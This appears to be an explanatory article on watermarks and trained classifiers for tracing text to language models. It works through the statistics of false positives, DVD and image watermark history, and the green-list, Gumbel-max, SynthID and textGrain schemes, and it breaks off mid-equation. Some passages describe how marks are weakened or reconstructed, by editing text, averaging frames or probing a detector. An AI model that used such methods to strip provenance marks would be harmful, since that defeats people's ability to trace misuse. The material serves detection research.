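# Watermarks and trained classifiers for tracing misuse of language models: which detection errors are tolerable at scale?

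## What it means to trace a text to a language model

Tracing a text to a language model means working out, from the wording alone, whether a system such as ChatGPT or Claude produced it. The question comes up when fraud or disinformation arrives in fluent prose that a machine could have written. Two kinds of tool can help. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider (the company that runs the model) adds to the model's word choices as it writes. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone who holds the provider's key, a secret number that fixes which choices the watermark favours, can test for it. A trained classifier, also called a post-hoc detector, needs no key. It is trained on examples of human and machine text, then scores a new text by style or word statistics. Both tools flag some texts wrongly and miss others, and how many of these errors are tolerable depends on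 what a flag is supposed to show.

### Four questions about one email

Consider an email that reaches the accounts department of a small manufacturer. It appears to come from a long-standing supplier. It is polite and free of spelling mistakes, it mentions an invoice that really is open, and it gives new bank details for the payment. A suspicious clerk could ask four different things about it:

1. Did a language model write it, whichever model that was?
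2. Did one particular provider's model write it?
3. Which account with that provider asked for it?
4. Did the sender use it to deceive?

In conversation these run together easily, and "an AI wrote this" soon turns into "this is a scam". The evidence for each is different.

A trained classifier examines only the finished text, and its result is mainly evidence about whether any machine wrote the email. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives examples of what such software picks up, such as unusually frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" or the word "quietly". *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes other detectors, which calculate how likely a language model would have been to choose each word. These tools do not need a provider's cooperation, so anyone can run them on any text, including the output of open-weight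 models, which anyone can download and run with or without a watermark. But their accuracy is limited by how much human and machine prose differ, and they can wrongly flag an email from a supplier who happens to write like a chatbot.

A watermark test gives evidence about whether one provider's model wrote a text. Anthropic explains that its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of it. A competitor's model has a different key and perhaps a different method, so Anthropic's detector cannot distinguish its output from a person's. OpenAI's detector likewise reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

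A positive watermark result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a detector found a strong Claude mark in the email, that would be good evidence that Claude wrote at least some of the wording, unless someone forged the mark. If it found no mark, a person, another company's model, an open-weight model or Claude itself could still have written the email. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, translation and very short passages among the reasons why Claude's own text may show no mark. OpenAI similarly warns developers that a "not detected" result from its image and audio checks does not rule out another company's model.

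Neither tool, as the companies describe them, identifies the account that produced a text. Anthropic states that nothing in its mark or key would let anyone recover the user, the organisation or the chat, and Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector reveals neither the user nor the prompts. Nemecek and colleagues describe two ways in which a provider could design a watermark that does identify the account. A multi-bit watermark carries a short message, such as an account identifier, which determines which key or which division of the vocabulary the model uses. The provider could also give each customer a separate key and try the keys on a suspicious text until one matched, in which case the text would not need to carry a message. The published version of SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method on which Anthropic bases its mark, carries no message. But nobody outside a company can tell from its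 texts whether it uses one key or thousands, so the public has to take the company's word for it. Without per-customer marking, the email can be traced to an account only through the provider's own records of who requested what, if it has kept any.

The wording of an email does not establish whether its sender meant to deceive. An honest supplier with shaky English might write the email himself, have Claude translate it, and send it with a genuine watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* made the same point about press officers who use Claude only to tidy up a release that a person drafted. A fraudster can also write his email without a model. OpenAI tells users of its image and audio checks that a signal does not identify who created the content or why, and the same holds for text. The clerk will find out whether the email is a fraud by ringing the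 supplier on a number she already has. Detection tools become useful afterwards, when someone wants to know whether a model wrote hundreds of similar emails and whether its provider should act.

Companies already use these tools. Google DeepMind watermarks text from the Gemini app and website, a practice that Nemecek and colleagues date to 2024. Anthropic's support page lists nineteen Claude models that now support its text watermark, including the newest, and the company offers its detector to eligible organisations in a private preview. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described the company's own watermark. A new European marking requirement prompted both Anthropic's watermark and OpenAI's. Rijo reports that business customers using OpenAI's models through its API could turn the watermark on immediately, while text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex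 was to carry it in the European Union within weeks.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

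How much the draw matters varies enormously from step to step. Anthropic offers two sentences to show this. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might well continue with "overcast" or with "grey", though hardly with "sugary". Entropy is the measure of this freedom. If a next-token distribution $P$ gives token $w$ the probability $P_w$, its entropy, in the notation of Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, is

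$$H(P) = -\sum_w P_w \log P_w$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of exactly one bit. Some invented probabilities give a feeling for the scale. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If "grey" has 0.4, "overcast" 0.3, "windy" 0.2 and "wet" 0.1, it is about 1.85 bits.

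Over a whole passage, the difference compounds. A hundred tokens at 1.85 bits each leave as much freedom as a choice among $2^{185}$ equally likely texts, a number with 56 digits. A hundred tokens at 0.08 bits each leave fewer than 300. Most prose mixes open and predictable steps, and usually has plenty of freedom in total. Anthropic's watermark derives from an approach that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he describes nearly every output of a language model as one sample from a cloud of exponentially many texts, all about equally good.

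A watermark of this type uses the key and the few preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number, to choose among the acceptable tokens. When only one token is acceptable, as after "2 + 2 =", that token carries no mark. Computer code therefore carries less of the mark than an essay does, because much of it has to be exact. Predictable wording is little help to a classifier either, because a person finishing the sentence about Newton would write the same word as the model.

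### Agreement by luck

Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random to the players, but an observer who knows the digits and the starting place can check the moves against them afterwards.

Suppose the players skip the digits of pi that a die cannot show, and the observer checks twenty moves and finds that ten agree with pi. The players may have rolled the die for some moves, much as an editor replaces some of a model's words. If they had rolled a fair die for every move, each move would have had a one in six chance of agreeing, and three or four agreements in twenty would be normal. Ten or more would occur in about six games out of 10,000.

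This is a complete statistical test. The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the moves have nothing to do with pi. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, here 0.0006. A longer record with the same proportion of agreements gives much stronger evidence. With twenty agreements in forty moves, the proportion is the same, but a fair die would produce at least that many only about once in 800,000 games. For the same reason, Anthropic's confidence that Claude contributed to a passage increases as the passage gets longer.

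For a text watermark, the null hypothesis is that the text was produced independently of the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, who analyse OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, express this hypothesis using a score for each token. Under the null hypothesis, the score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, regardless of the preceding text. Watermarked tokens tend to score higher, but if a human editor replaces some of them, the scores of the replacements are uniformly distributed again.

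This definition does not depend on whether a person wrote the text. The null hypothesis for OpenAI's key is true of a letter written by a person, by Claude, or by an open-weight model without OpenAI's watermark, and one would expect a high p-value from any of them.

It is also easy to read too much into a low p-value. Here, 0.0006 is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the players used an honest die, not the probability that they used one. If hardly anyone takes their Monopoly rolls from a table of digits, a lucky run with a real die may still be the likelier explanation. Anthropic writes that, when the words fit the key, one can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". Calculating that probability from a p-value also requires at least the base rate, which is the share of all checked texts that have the property being tested for.

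### Two errors and a threshold

To turn scores into decisions, whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it. The two possible errors are false positives, which are flagged texts that lack the property tested for, and missed texts, which have the property but are not flagged. The invented counts below show one detector at two thresholds, with 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked texts.

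| Threshold | Texts checked | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,000 watermarked | 900 | 100 |
| Lower | 1,000 unwatermarked | 50 | 950 |
| Higher | 1,000 watermarked | 700 | 300 |
| Higher | 1,000 unwatermarked | 10 | 990 |

The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the property that the detector flags, which is 5% at the lower threshold and 1% at the higher one. The detection rate is the share of texts with the property that it flags, which is 90% at the lower threshold and 70% at the higher one. Raising the threshold meant that 40 fewer unwatermarked texts were flagged, but 200 more watermarked texts were missed. To improve both rates at once, the operator needs a better score or longer texts.

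With a watermark, the operator can set the detection threshold as a p-value. A detector that flags only texts with a p-value of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of texts produced independently of the key, provided the p-value calculation is correct. This limit applies to a single test with a single key. If a provider gave each of its 10,000 customers a separate key and tested the clerk's email against all of them, the email would match about a hundred keys at that threshold even if it had no connection to any of them. To trace accounts this way, the provider would need a far smaller p-value threshold.

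An operator can also leave borderline texts unclassified. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's released detector has two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores between them. Fewer borderline texts are then misclassified, but someone still has to decide what to do with the uncertain ones.

Whether a result is an error depends on what the tool tests for, and classifiers and watermark detectors test for different things. If Claude wrote the email to the clerk, a classifier that flags it as machine-written is correct, but a detector for OpenAI's watermark that flags it has produced a false positive. If the supplier wrote the letter and Claude translated it, Claude chose every word of the translation, so a detector that finds Claude's watermark there is correct, even if the result badly misleads a clerk looking for fraud.

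Watermarks and classifiers also differ in how developers determine their false-positive rates. For a watermark, developers can calculate the rate from the threshold and the null hypothesis before running the detector on any human text. They can't do this for a classifier, because nobody can write down the probability distribution of everything that people write. Instead, they have to collect human texts, run the classifier on them and count the flags, and the result is a rate for those texts.

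## The secret-key test in image and audio watermarking

Engineers were already testing content against a secret key in the 1990s, to protect films, pictures and music from copying. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) proposed hiding a long list of random numbers in each work, each too small to see or hear. "Spread spectrum" is a term from radio, where a sender spreads a message over a much wider band than it needs, following a code that the receiver also has. The watermark similarly spreads one faint signal over many parts of a picture. No single part reveals it, but a detector with the key can add up the evidence from all of them.

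### Correlating a picture with a pattern

Suppose a black-and-white picture has $n$ pixels, and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ minus the picture's average brightness. The secret key generates a pattern of $n$ independent numbers $m_i$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To mark the picture, the owner adds a small multiple $a$ of the pattern, so that $x_i$ becomes $x_i + a\,m_i$. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that Cox and colleagues instead altered the components that matter most to a picture's appearance, so that nobody could remove the mark without damaging the picture. The example here uses pixels because they are easier to follow and the arithmetic is the same.

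To test a picture with brightness values $y_i$, the detector multiplies each value by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the products:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, y_i$$

In an unmarked picture, bright pixels fall on positive and negative pattern numbers about equally often, so the products largely cancel when summed. Marking the picture adds $a\sum m_i^2$ to the sum, which is roughly $an$ and does not cancel.

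Whether a given $C$ is large depends on how much it varies by luck. For any fixed picture and a pattern drawn independently of it, $C$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sum y_i^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a score on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{\sum m_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum y_i^2}}$$

If the detector flags every picture with $z$ at or above a threshold $T$, its false-positive rate is

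$$P(z \ge T) = 1 - \Phi(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With other random patterns the formula is an approximation, and usually a good one, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, 4.75 gives one in a million, and 7.03 gives one in a trillion. Making the test ten billion times stricter therefore only triples the threshold.

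The developers can calculate this rate in advance because all the randomness comes from the key, whatever the picture shows.

### One false alarm in a trillion

In the late 1990s, film studios, electronics makers and computer companies planned to build watermark detectors into DVD players and recorders. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes a mark that would indicate whether a recorder's owner could copy a film freely, once or never. The recorder would enforce that limit. A false positive would block legitimate use. A couple might never be able to watch their wedding video, for example, and if part of the Super Bowl triggered the detector, nobody could record the game.

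The industry's 1997 call for proposals set a surprisingly lax limit of one false alarm in 400 hours of operation, according to *IBM DataHiding Proposal* (Morimoto, 1997). IBM offered one in 28,000 hours, which at one test every ten seconds is a false-positive rate of $10^{-7}$ per test. Pioneer, which belonged to the same coalition of companies as IBM, specified a rate of $10^{-12}$ or less per detection for its DVD video watermark.

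An invented example shows why anyone would want such a low false-alarm rate. A million recorders that each run for six hours a day and test every ten seconds carry out about 2.2 billion tests daily. A rate of $10^{-7}$ per test would produce about 216 false alarms a day, and a rate of $10^{-12}$ about one every fifteen months. These figures assume that the errors are scattered at random, but the Super Bowl example suggests they are not, because every recorder tests the same broadcast for the same pattern. If a false alarm stops one machine from recording, it will probably stop them all.

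The designers could set such a strict threshold partly because missing a mark did not matter much to them. Morimoto points out that the detector checks the film again every few seconds, so one miss only delays the refusal. The detector can also pool evidence from several frames. If processing weakens the mark to a fraction $r$ of its strength, the detector needs $1/r^2$ times as many frames to be equally reliable. In Morimoto's worst case, noise reduction, compression and conversion to an analogue signal leave 54% of the mark's strength, so the detector needs about 3.4 times as many frames.

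Giving a detector more chances to find a mark also raises its false-positive rate, unless the threshold rises too. For a false-positive rate of $10^{-7}$, IBM's threshold was 6.2 with four hidden bits in each frame and 6.9 with eight, whereas a single normally distributed score would need only 5.2. Bloom and colleagues describe the same problem with resized films, where a detector that tries many possible sizes gives unmarked video many chances to match.

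### Counting matching bits

Many newer systems hide a message of ones and zeros in the picture or recording. A neural network, the extractor, reads a string of bits from whatever it receives, marked or not, and the detector counts how many agree with the expected message. If each of $n$ bits from unmarked content matches with probability one half, independently of the others, the probability of at least $k$ matches is

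$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ matches}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 2^{-n}$$

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) adjusted an image generator so that all its pictures carry a 48-bit message. An unmarked picture would match all 48 bits by chance with probability $2^{-48}$, or about one in 280 trillion. Requiring a perfect match would miss many marked pictures that had been cropped or compressed, so they required at least 41 matching bits, for a target false-positive rate of one in a million. By the same calculation, the rate at that threshold is about three in ten million. When they assigned a different message to each of 1,000 users and compared every picture with all 1,000 messages, they had to raise the threshold to 44.

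Two of the audio watermarks that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, WavMark and AudioSeal, carry messages of only 16 bits. All 16 bits match by chance once in 65,536 tries, so even requiring a perfect match can't bring the false-positive rate down to one in a million.

These calculations hold only if the unmarked content is independent of the key, the key stays secret, and the developers know or have measured how the score is distributed on unmarked content.

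### Is the content independent of the key?

*VideoMarkBench* (2025) bases independence on how the provider chooses the message. If the provider picks it at random, the bits that an extractor reads from an unmarked picture are independent of the message, so a photographer who has never seen it can match it only by chance.

The argument holds only if the detector compares the extracted bits with one particular message. TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, has an error-correcting decoder that reports a mark whenever the bits are close enough to any of $2^{61}$ valid messages. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran its variants on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions (untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped). Depending on the variant, the decoder found a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. They recommend that a verifier test for the one message it expects. By the formula above, a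 false-positive rate of one in a million then requires at least 74 of TrustMark's 100 transmitted bits to match.

"The watermark's false-positive rate" can refer to two very different numbers for the same pictures and extractor, depending on what the operator tests for.

### Does the key stay secret?

If the secret pattern leaks, anyone who has it can add it to their own picture, and the detector will flag that picture however strict its threshold. The leak doesn't make an unmarked photograph any more likely to match, but a match no longer shows that the provider's system made the picture.

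Secrecy was a weak point of the DVD plan because the plan would have put detectors in people's homes. Morimoto lists reverse engineering of the detector chip among the threats. Bloom and colleagues describe two attacks that do not require opening the machine. If the pattern is the same in every frame, an attacker can reveal it by averaging many frames. Otherwise, the attacker can degrade a marked frame little by little, observe when the detector stops responding, and use that to reconstruct the mark.

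Google DeepMind's image watermark has an advantage in this respect. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) distinguish between keeping a watermarking system inside the company, offering it to other companies as a service, and publishing the models. Only the first option lets the company tightly control who sees the secrets and how often anyone may query the detector. They therefore aim to make attacks by outsiders impractical at scale, and consider perfect security impossible. The open systems in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues let anyone download the network that adds the marks, so at most the message itself remains secret.

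### Is the score's distribution known?

The binomial formula treats the extracted bits as tosses of a fair coin, but the bits from real extractors can be far from random. If an extractor read the same 48 bits from every unmarked photograph, the probability of a false match before the provider drew its message at random would still be about three in ten million, as the formula gives. Once the provider had drawn the message, either every unmarked photograph would match or none would. The formula gives the average false-match rate over all the messages the provider might draw, which can differ greatly from the rate for the one it uses.

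Fernandez and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their system. The bits extracted from unmarked pictures were strongly biased and correlated with one another, so the researchers added a mathematical transformation to remove both effects. Gowal and colleagues go further and reject the fair-coin model for their decisions because, they say, it usually does not fit.

The damage may be small in practice. *WARP* (2026) compared calculated false-positive rates for TrustMark with rates measured on 100,000 unmarked photographs. A statistical test showed that the bits were not perfectly independent and fair, but at false-positive rates of 1% and below, the choice between calculation and measurement made little difference to the share of marked pictures detected. This is reassuring for rates of one in a thousand, but the sample is too small to check a rate of one in a million or one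 in a trillion.

SynthID-Image has no formula to fall back on. A neural network gives each picture a detection score, and nobody can derive from first principles how those scores are distributed. Gowal and colleagues instead propose ranking a new picture's score among the scores of $n$ unmarked calibration pictures:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration pictures that score at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

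This p-value assumes only that the new picture comes from the same sort of population as the calibration pictures, without relying on a bell curve or fair coin flips. But with $n$ calibration pictures, it can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. The limit is about one in 10,000 with 10,000 calibration pictures, and reaching Pioneer's rate would require a trillion pictures. Gowal and colleagues report their tests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of marked pictures after a range of common edits.

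Small calibration sets can push the false-positive rate above its target, even when the target is as high as 1%. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds at the 99th percentile of the scores of 100 unmarked images, which should give a false-positive rate of 1%. On 500 new images, five of the methods produced rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. Some of this excess is expected, because the 99th percentile of 100 scores is practically the second-highest score, and a new score from the same distribution exceeds the second-highest of 100 about 2% of the time. The ranking formula avoids this error because, with 100 calibration images, it gives a p-value below 0.01 only to an image that scores higher than all of them.

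Some developers extrapolate instead. *ShapeMark* (2026) fitted a curve to the highest scores among 10,000 unmarked samples and used it to set a threshold for one false positive in a million, a rate a hundred times lower than that sample could measure directly. The paper cautions in an appendix that the threshold depends on how well the curve fits, and recommends using more unmarked samples before deploying such a detector.

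The evidence for audio is even thinner. AudioSeal's 16 bits are too few for the matching test, so Kazempourradi and colleagues relied on its detection score, the share of audio frames that its network classifies as watermarked. They set the threshold at 0.8, and no unmarked recording scored above 0.24. But they had only 46 independent clips, and zero false alarms in 46 clips is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7.7%. They calculate that showing the rate is below 0.1% would require 3,688 unmarked sources without a single false alarm.

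### From a million pixels to 200 tokens

Images have one great advantage over text, which is their size. In a marked picture the signal grows in proportion to the number of pixels $n$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. On average, the score is therefore about

$$z \approx \delta \sqrt{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect per element, meaning how far the mark shifts each element relative to the element's ordinary variation. Suppose the brightness values in a picture run from 0 to 255 and have a standard deviation of 50. A pattern with a strength of half a brightness level gives $\delta = 0.01$. That is far too faint to notice, but over a million pixels it produces $z = 10$, a score that an unmarked picture would reach about once in $10^{23}$ tries.

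The same formula applies to a text watermark, with tokens in place of pixels. The table gives the effect per element needed for an average score of 4.75, which is the threshold for one false positive in a million, and for an average score of 10.

| Content | Elements | Effect for $z = 4.75$ | Effect for $z = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large image | 1,000,000 pixels | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| DVD frame | 345,600 pixels | 0.008 | 0.017 |
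| Long article | 1,000 tokens | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Email | 200 tokens | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Short post | 50 tokens | 0.67 | 1.41 |

To match the image's score of 10, each token of a 200-token email would need about 70 times the effect of a pixel. Token scores that are uniform between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the watermark would have to raise the average score to about 0.70. Fully predictable tokens carry no mark, so if they make up half of the email, the other half must average 0.91. The text watermark is also easier to notice, because a reader may well spot an odd word, but nobody will see a change of half a brightness level.

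An operator who can accept more false positives can use a weaker mark. Catching nine emails in ten at a false-positive rate of 1% requires an average score of about 3.6, which takes an effect of 0.26 per token. At Pioneer's rate of one in a trillion, the required effect would be 0.59 per token.

The developers of a text watermark can calculate the score's distribution more easily, however, because they decide how the key scores each possible token, although repeated phrases can make the calculation inaccurate. In this respect, a text watermark is more like the random patterns of 1997 than like SynthID-Image.

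## How a text watermark turns word choices into a p-value

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a text watermark as having three parts. A random seed generator combines the secret key with the last few tokens. A sampling algorithm uses the seed to choose the next token. A scoring function later measures how well a finished text fits the key. The detector can recompute the seeds from the text, so in the basic schemes it needs only the key, the text and the provider's way of splitting text into tokens, not the prompt or the language model.

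The seed depends on neighbouring words, not on a token's position, so the detector can also test a passage cut from a longer answer. The Meta watermark described in *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the three preceding tokens, so replacing one token changes only the scores of that token and the next three.

### Green words and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduces the green-list scheme, which is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose a model has written "The weather today is cold and". Raschka (2026), in lecture slides on Claude's watermark, gives the next word these probabilities: "grey" 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05. The green-list scheme then takes four steps.

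1. The software feeds the key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, into a hash function. This function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. The number seeds a random-number generator, which splits the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the example here, each list gets half the vocabulary.
3. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's raw score for every green token. When it converts the raw scores into probabilities, this multiplies the weight of each green token by $e^\delta$, before rescaling everything to add up to 1.
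4. It draws the next token from the new probabilities, and starts again with a new split.

Setting $\delta = 2$ multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "cloudy" are green, their combined probability rises from 35% to 80%. The next word has a different green list.

The push has little effect where only one word fits. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 and falls on the red list, while the single alternative is green, its probability drops only to 0.93. A harder version of the scheme forbids red words altogether, so about half the time the model could not finish the title of Newton's book. Even the softer version changes the model's probabilities, so it gives up some writing quality for a stronger signal. Later schemes try to avoid this loss.

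To test a text, the detector recreates the split at every token and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key has no way of knowing which words are green, so each of their words is green with probability one half. As with the patterns in pictures, the content makes no difference. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, and the detector finds $G$ green tokens among $T$, the score is

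$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which has approximately a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token email written without the key contains 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The $z$ thresholds are the same as for pictures. A false-positive rate of 1% requires $z = 2.33$, or at least 117 green tokens, and a rate of one in a million requires $z = 4.75$, or at least 134. The exact binomial calculation gives the same two token counts. Raising the threshold by 17 tokens therefore lowers the false-positive rate by a factor of ten thousand.

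If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, the email has 140 green tokens and a p-value of about eight in a billion. A 50-token post needs a higher green share than the email to reach the same false-positive rate, with 34 green tokens (68%) for 1% and 42 (84%) for one in a million.

### A race between words

Scott Aaronson's scheme, developed with Hendrik Kirchner at OpenAI, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. It is usually called Gumbel-max, after the Gumbel probability distribution, which appears in the mathematics.

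Sander and colleagues describe it as a race. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate word $v$ a number $u_v$ between 0 and 1. The word runs along a lane of length $-\ln u_v$, at a speed equal to its probability $p_v$, and the model writes whichever word finishes first:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\min_v \frac{-\ln u_v}{p_v}$$

Here is one such race, with invented keyed numbers.

| Word | Probability $p$ | Keyed number $u$ | Lane length | Finishing time | Score if chosen |
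|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 0.43 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 2.30 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 0.92 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 5.75 | 1.39 |

"Overcast" wins because its lane is so short. "Cloudy" is a slow runner, and would have needed a number above 0.98 to beat it.

Averaged over random keys, the race picks each word with exactly the probability the model gave it. If $u_v$ is uniform, the lane length has an exponential distribution, which describes waiting times for events that happen at a constant rate. Dividing by $p_v$ turns it into the waiting time for an event with rate $p_v$. Among several such events, the probability that a given one happens first is proportional to its rate, so "grey" wins half of all races.

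The detector does not know the model's probabilities. It looks up the keyed number of the word that actually appears in the text and gives it the score

$$s = -\ln(1 - u)$$

Winners tend to have high keyed numbers, and so high scores. Under the null hypothesis, $u$ is uniform, and the score has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum $S$ of $n$ independent scores then has a Gamma distribution, whose tail gives the p-value directly:

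$$p = e^{-S}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{S^k}{k!}$$

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee point out that such a sum amounts to Fisher's method, a well-known way to combine p-values. A keyed number at least as high as $u$ comes up by chance with probability $1-u$, so each token gives a p-value, and the sum combines them.

For 200 tokens, the expected total without a watermark is 200. The threshold is about 234 for a false-positive rate of 1% and about 275 for one in a million. Even short texts can give low p-values when the scores are high. In an example by Sander and colleagues, a sentence with ten scored tokens has a total score of 23.9. The expected total without a watermark is 10, so the p-value is 0.00046.

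A watermark raises a text's total more when the next word is less predictable. A word that was certain to come next scores 1 on average, the same as a word written without the key. A chosen word that had a probability of one half averages 1.5, and one that had a probability of one tenth averages 2.9. For the weather sentence, the average over all four words is about 1.89. If every choice in a 200-token email were as open as that one, the total would average 378, far above both thresholds. If three quarters of the tokens were certain and the rest were that open, the total would average 244, which is above the 1% threshold but below the one-in-a-million threshold.

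### Unbiased, but how free?

A drawback of the race is that, with one fixed key, the same preceding words always produce the same keyed numbers and the same winner. Someone who sends a prompt twice gets the same answer word for word, so they can't get alternative drafts by resending it.

Specialists call a watermark unbiased, or distortion-free, if the word probabilities averaged over all possible keys equal the model's own. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's textGrain report, gave an example in an interview with China Science Daily (樊晓丽 [Fan Xiaoli], 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In his example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%.

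A provider normally uses one key, though, and under that key a 50/50 choice becomes 70/30. Its entropy falls from one bit to 0.88 bits, a loss of about 12%. Gumbel-max is also unbiased, but it removes all of the entropy. A watermark that removed none would carry no signal, because the words would be independent of the key.

This freedom sets a limit on detection. Sander and colleagues prove that no unbiased scheme can get more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from it. Combined with a standard inequality from information theory, their result implies that the key must remove at least 5.5 bits over the whole text to catch nine in ten watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at least 17.5 bits at a rate of one in a million. Actual detectors need more because they don't use all the evidence.

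### A tournament of candidates

SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude, leaves part of each word choice to ordinary chance. The software draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and chooses among them in a knockout tournament. The key and the preceding tokens assign each word in the vocabulary one random bit for each round. In each match, a word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and a coin toss decides a tie.

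A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. Raschka gives "grey" the bits 1, 0, 1. The table lists these bits with the others from the slide, and adds each word's probability after each round.

| Word | Bits | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1, 0, 1 | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.627 | 0.824 |
| overcast | 0, 1, 0 | 0.300 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.079 |
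| gloomy | 0, 0, 1 | 0.150 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| cloudy | 1, 0, 0 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

A match between two candidates changes the probability of a word from $p$ to

$$p' = p\,(1 + g - G)$$

where $g$ is the word's bit in that round and $G$ is the total probability of all words with a 1. In round 1, "grey" and "cloudy" have a 1, so $G = 0.55$ and the probability of "grey" is multiplied by 1.45. Over random keys, $g$ and $G$ both average one half. The multiplier therefore averages 1, and the scheme is unbiased.

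This formula also makes the method practical. Google's usual setting has 30 rounds, and playing them out would require more than a billion candidates for every token, but the software can apply the formula 30 times instead. With more rounds, the winner depends more on the key and less on chance.

The simplest score is the share of ones among the bits of all the words in the text. Under the null hypothesis, every bit is a fair coin toss. A 200-token text has 6,000 bits, of which about 3,000 should be ones, with a standard deviation of 39. The threshold is about 3,091 ones for a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 3,185, only 53% of the bits, for a rate of one in a million.

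The early rounds provide most of the signal, because once they have made one word a strong favourite, the later rounds have little effect on the choice. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also use a weighted average in which the early rounds count for more. The developers fix the weights in advance, so they can still work out how the score varies by chance.

### OpenAI's entropy budget

In SynthID-Text, the number of rounds and the probabilities at each step determine how much freedom the key removes. With OpenAI's textGrain, developers instead start by choosing an entropy budget $\beta$, between 0 and 1, which is the largest share of a token's entropy that the key may remove on average. The software then searches for the strongest mark within that budget.

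The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), reproduces an example from OpenAI's technical report. After "The morning was", the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.30, "cold" 0.25, "mild" 0.15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 0.10 each.

First, the software uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into blocks at random. This example has three blocks: "warm" and "calm", with a total probability of 0.40; "cold" and "sunny", with 0.35; and "mild" and "bright", with 0.25. The software then builds a table with a row for each block and a number of equally likely columns, and fills each cell with a random number from the key.

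Next, the software distributes probability over the cells, putting as much as it can where the keyed numbers are high. In the notation of Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, if $\pi(b,j)$ is the probability in the cell for block $b$ and column $j$, and $G_{bj}$ is the keyed number there, it solves

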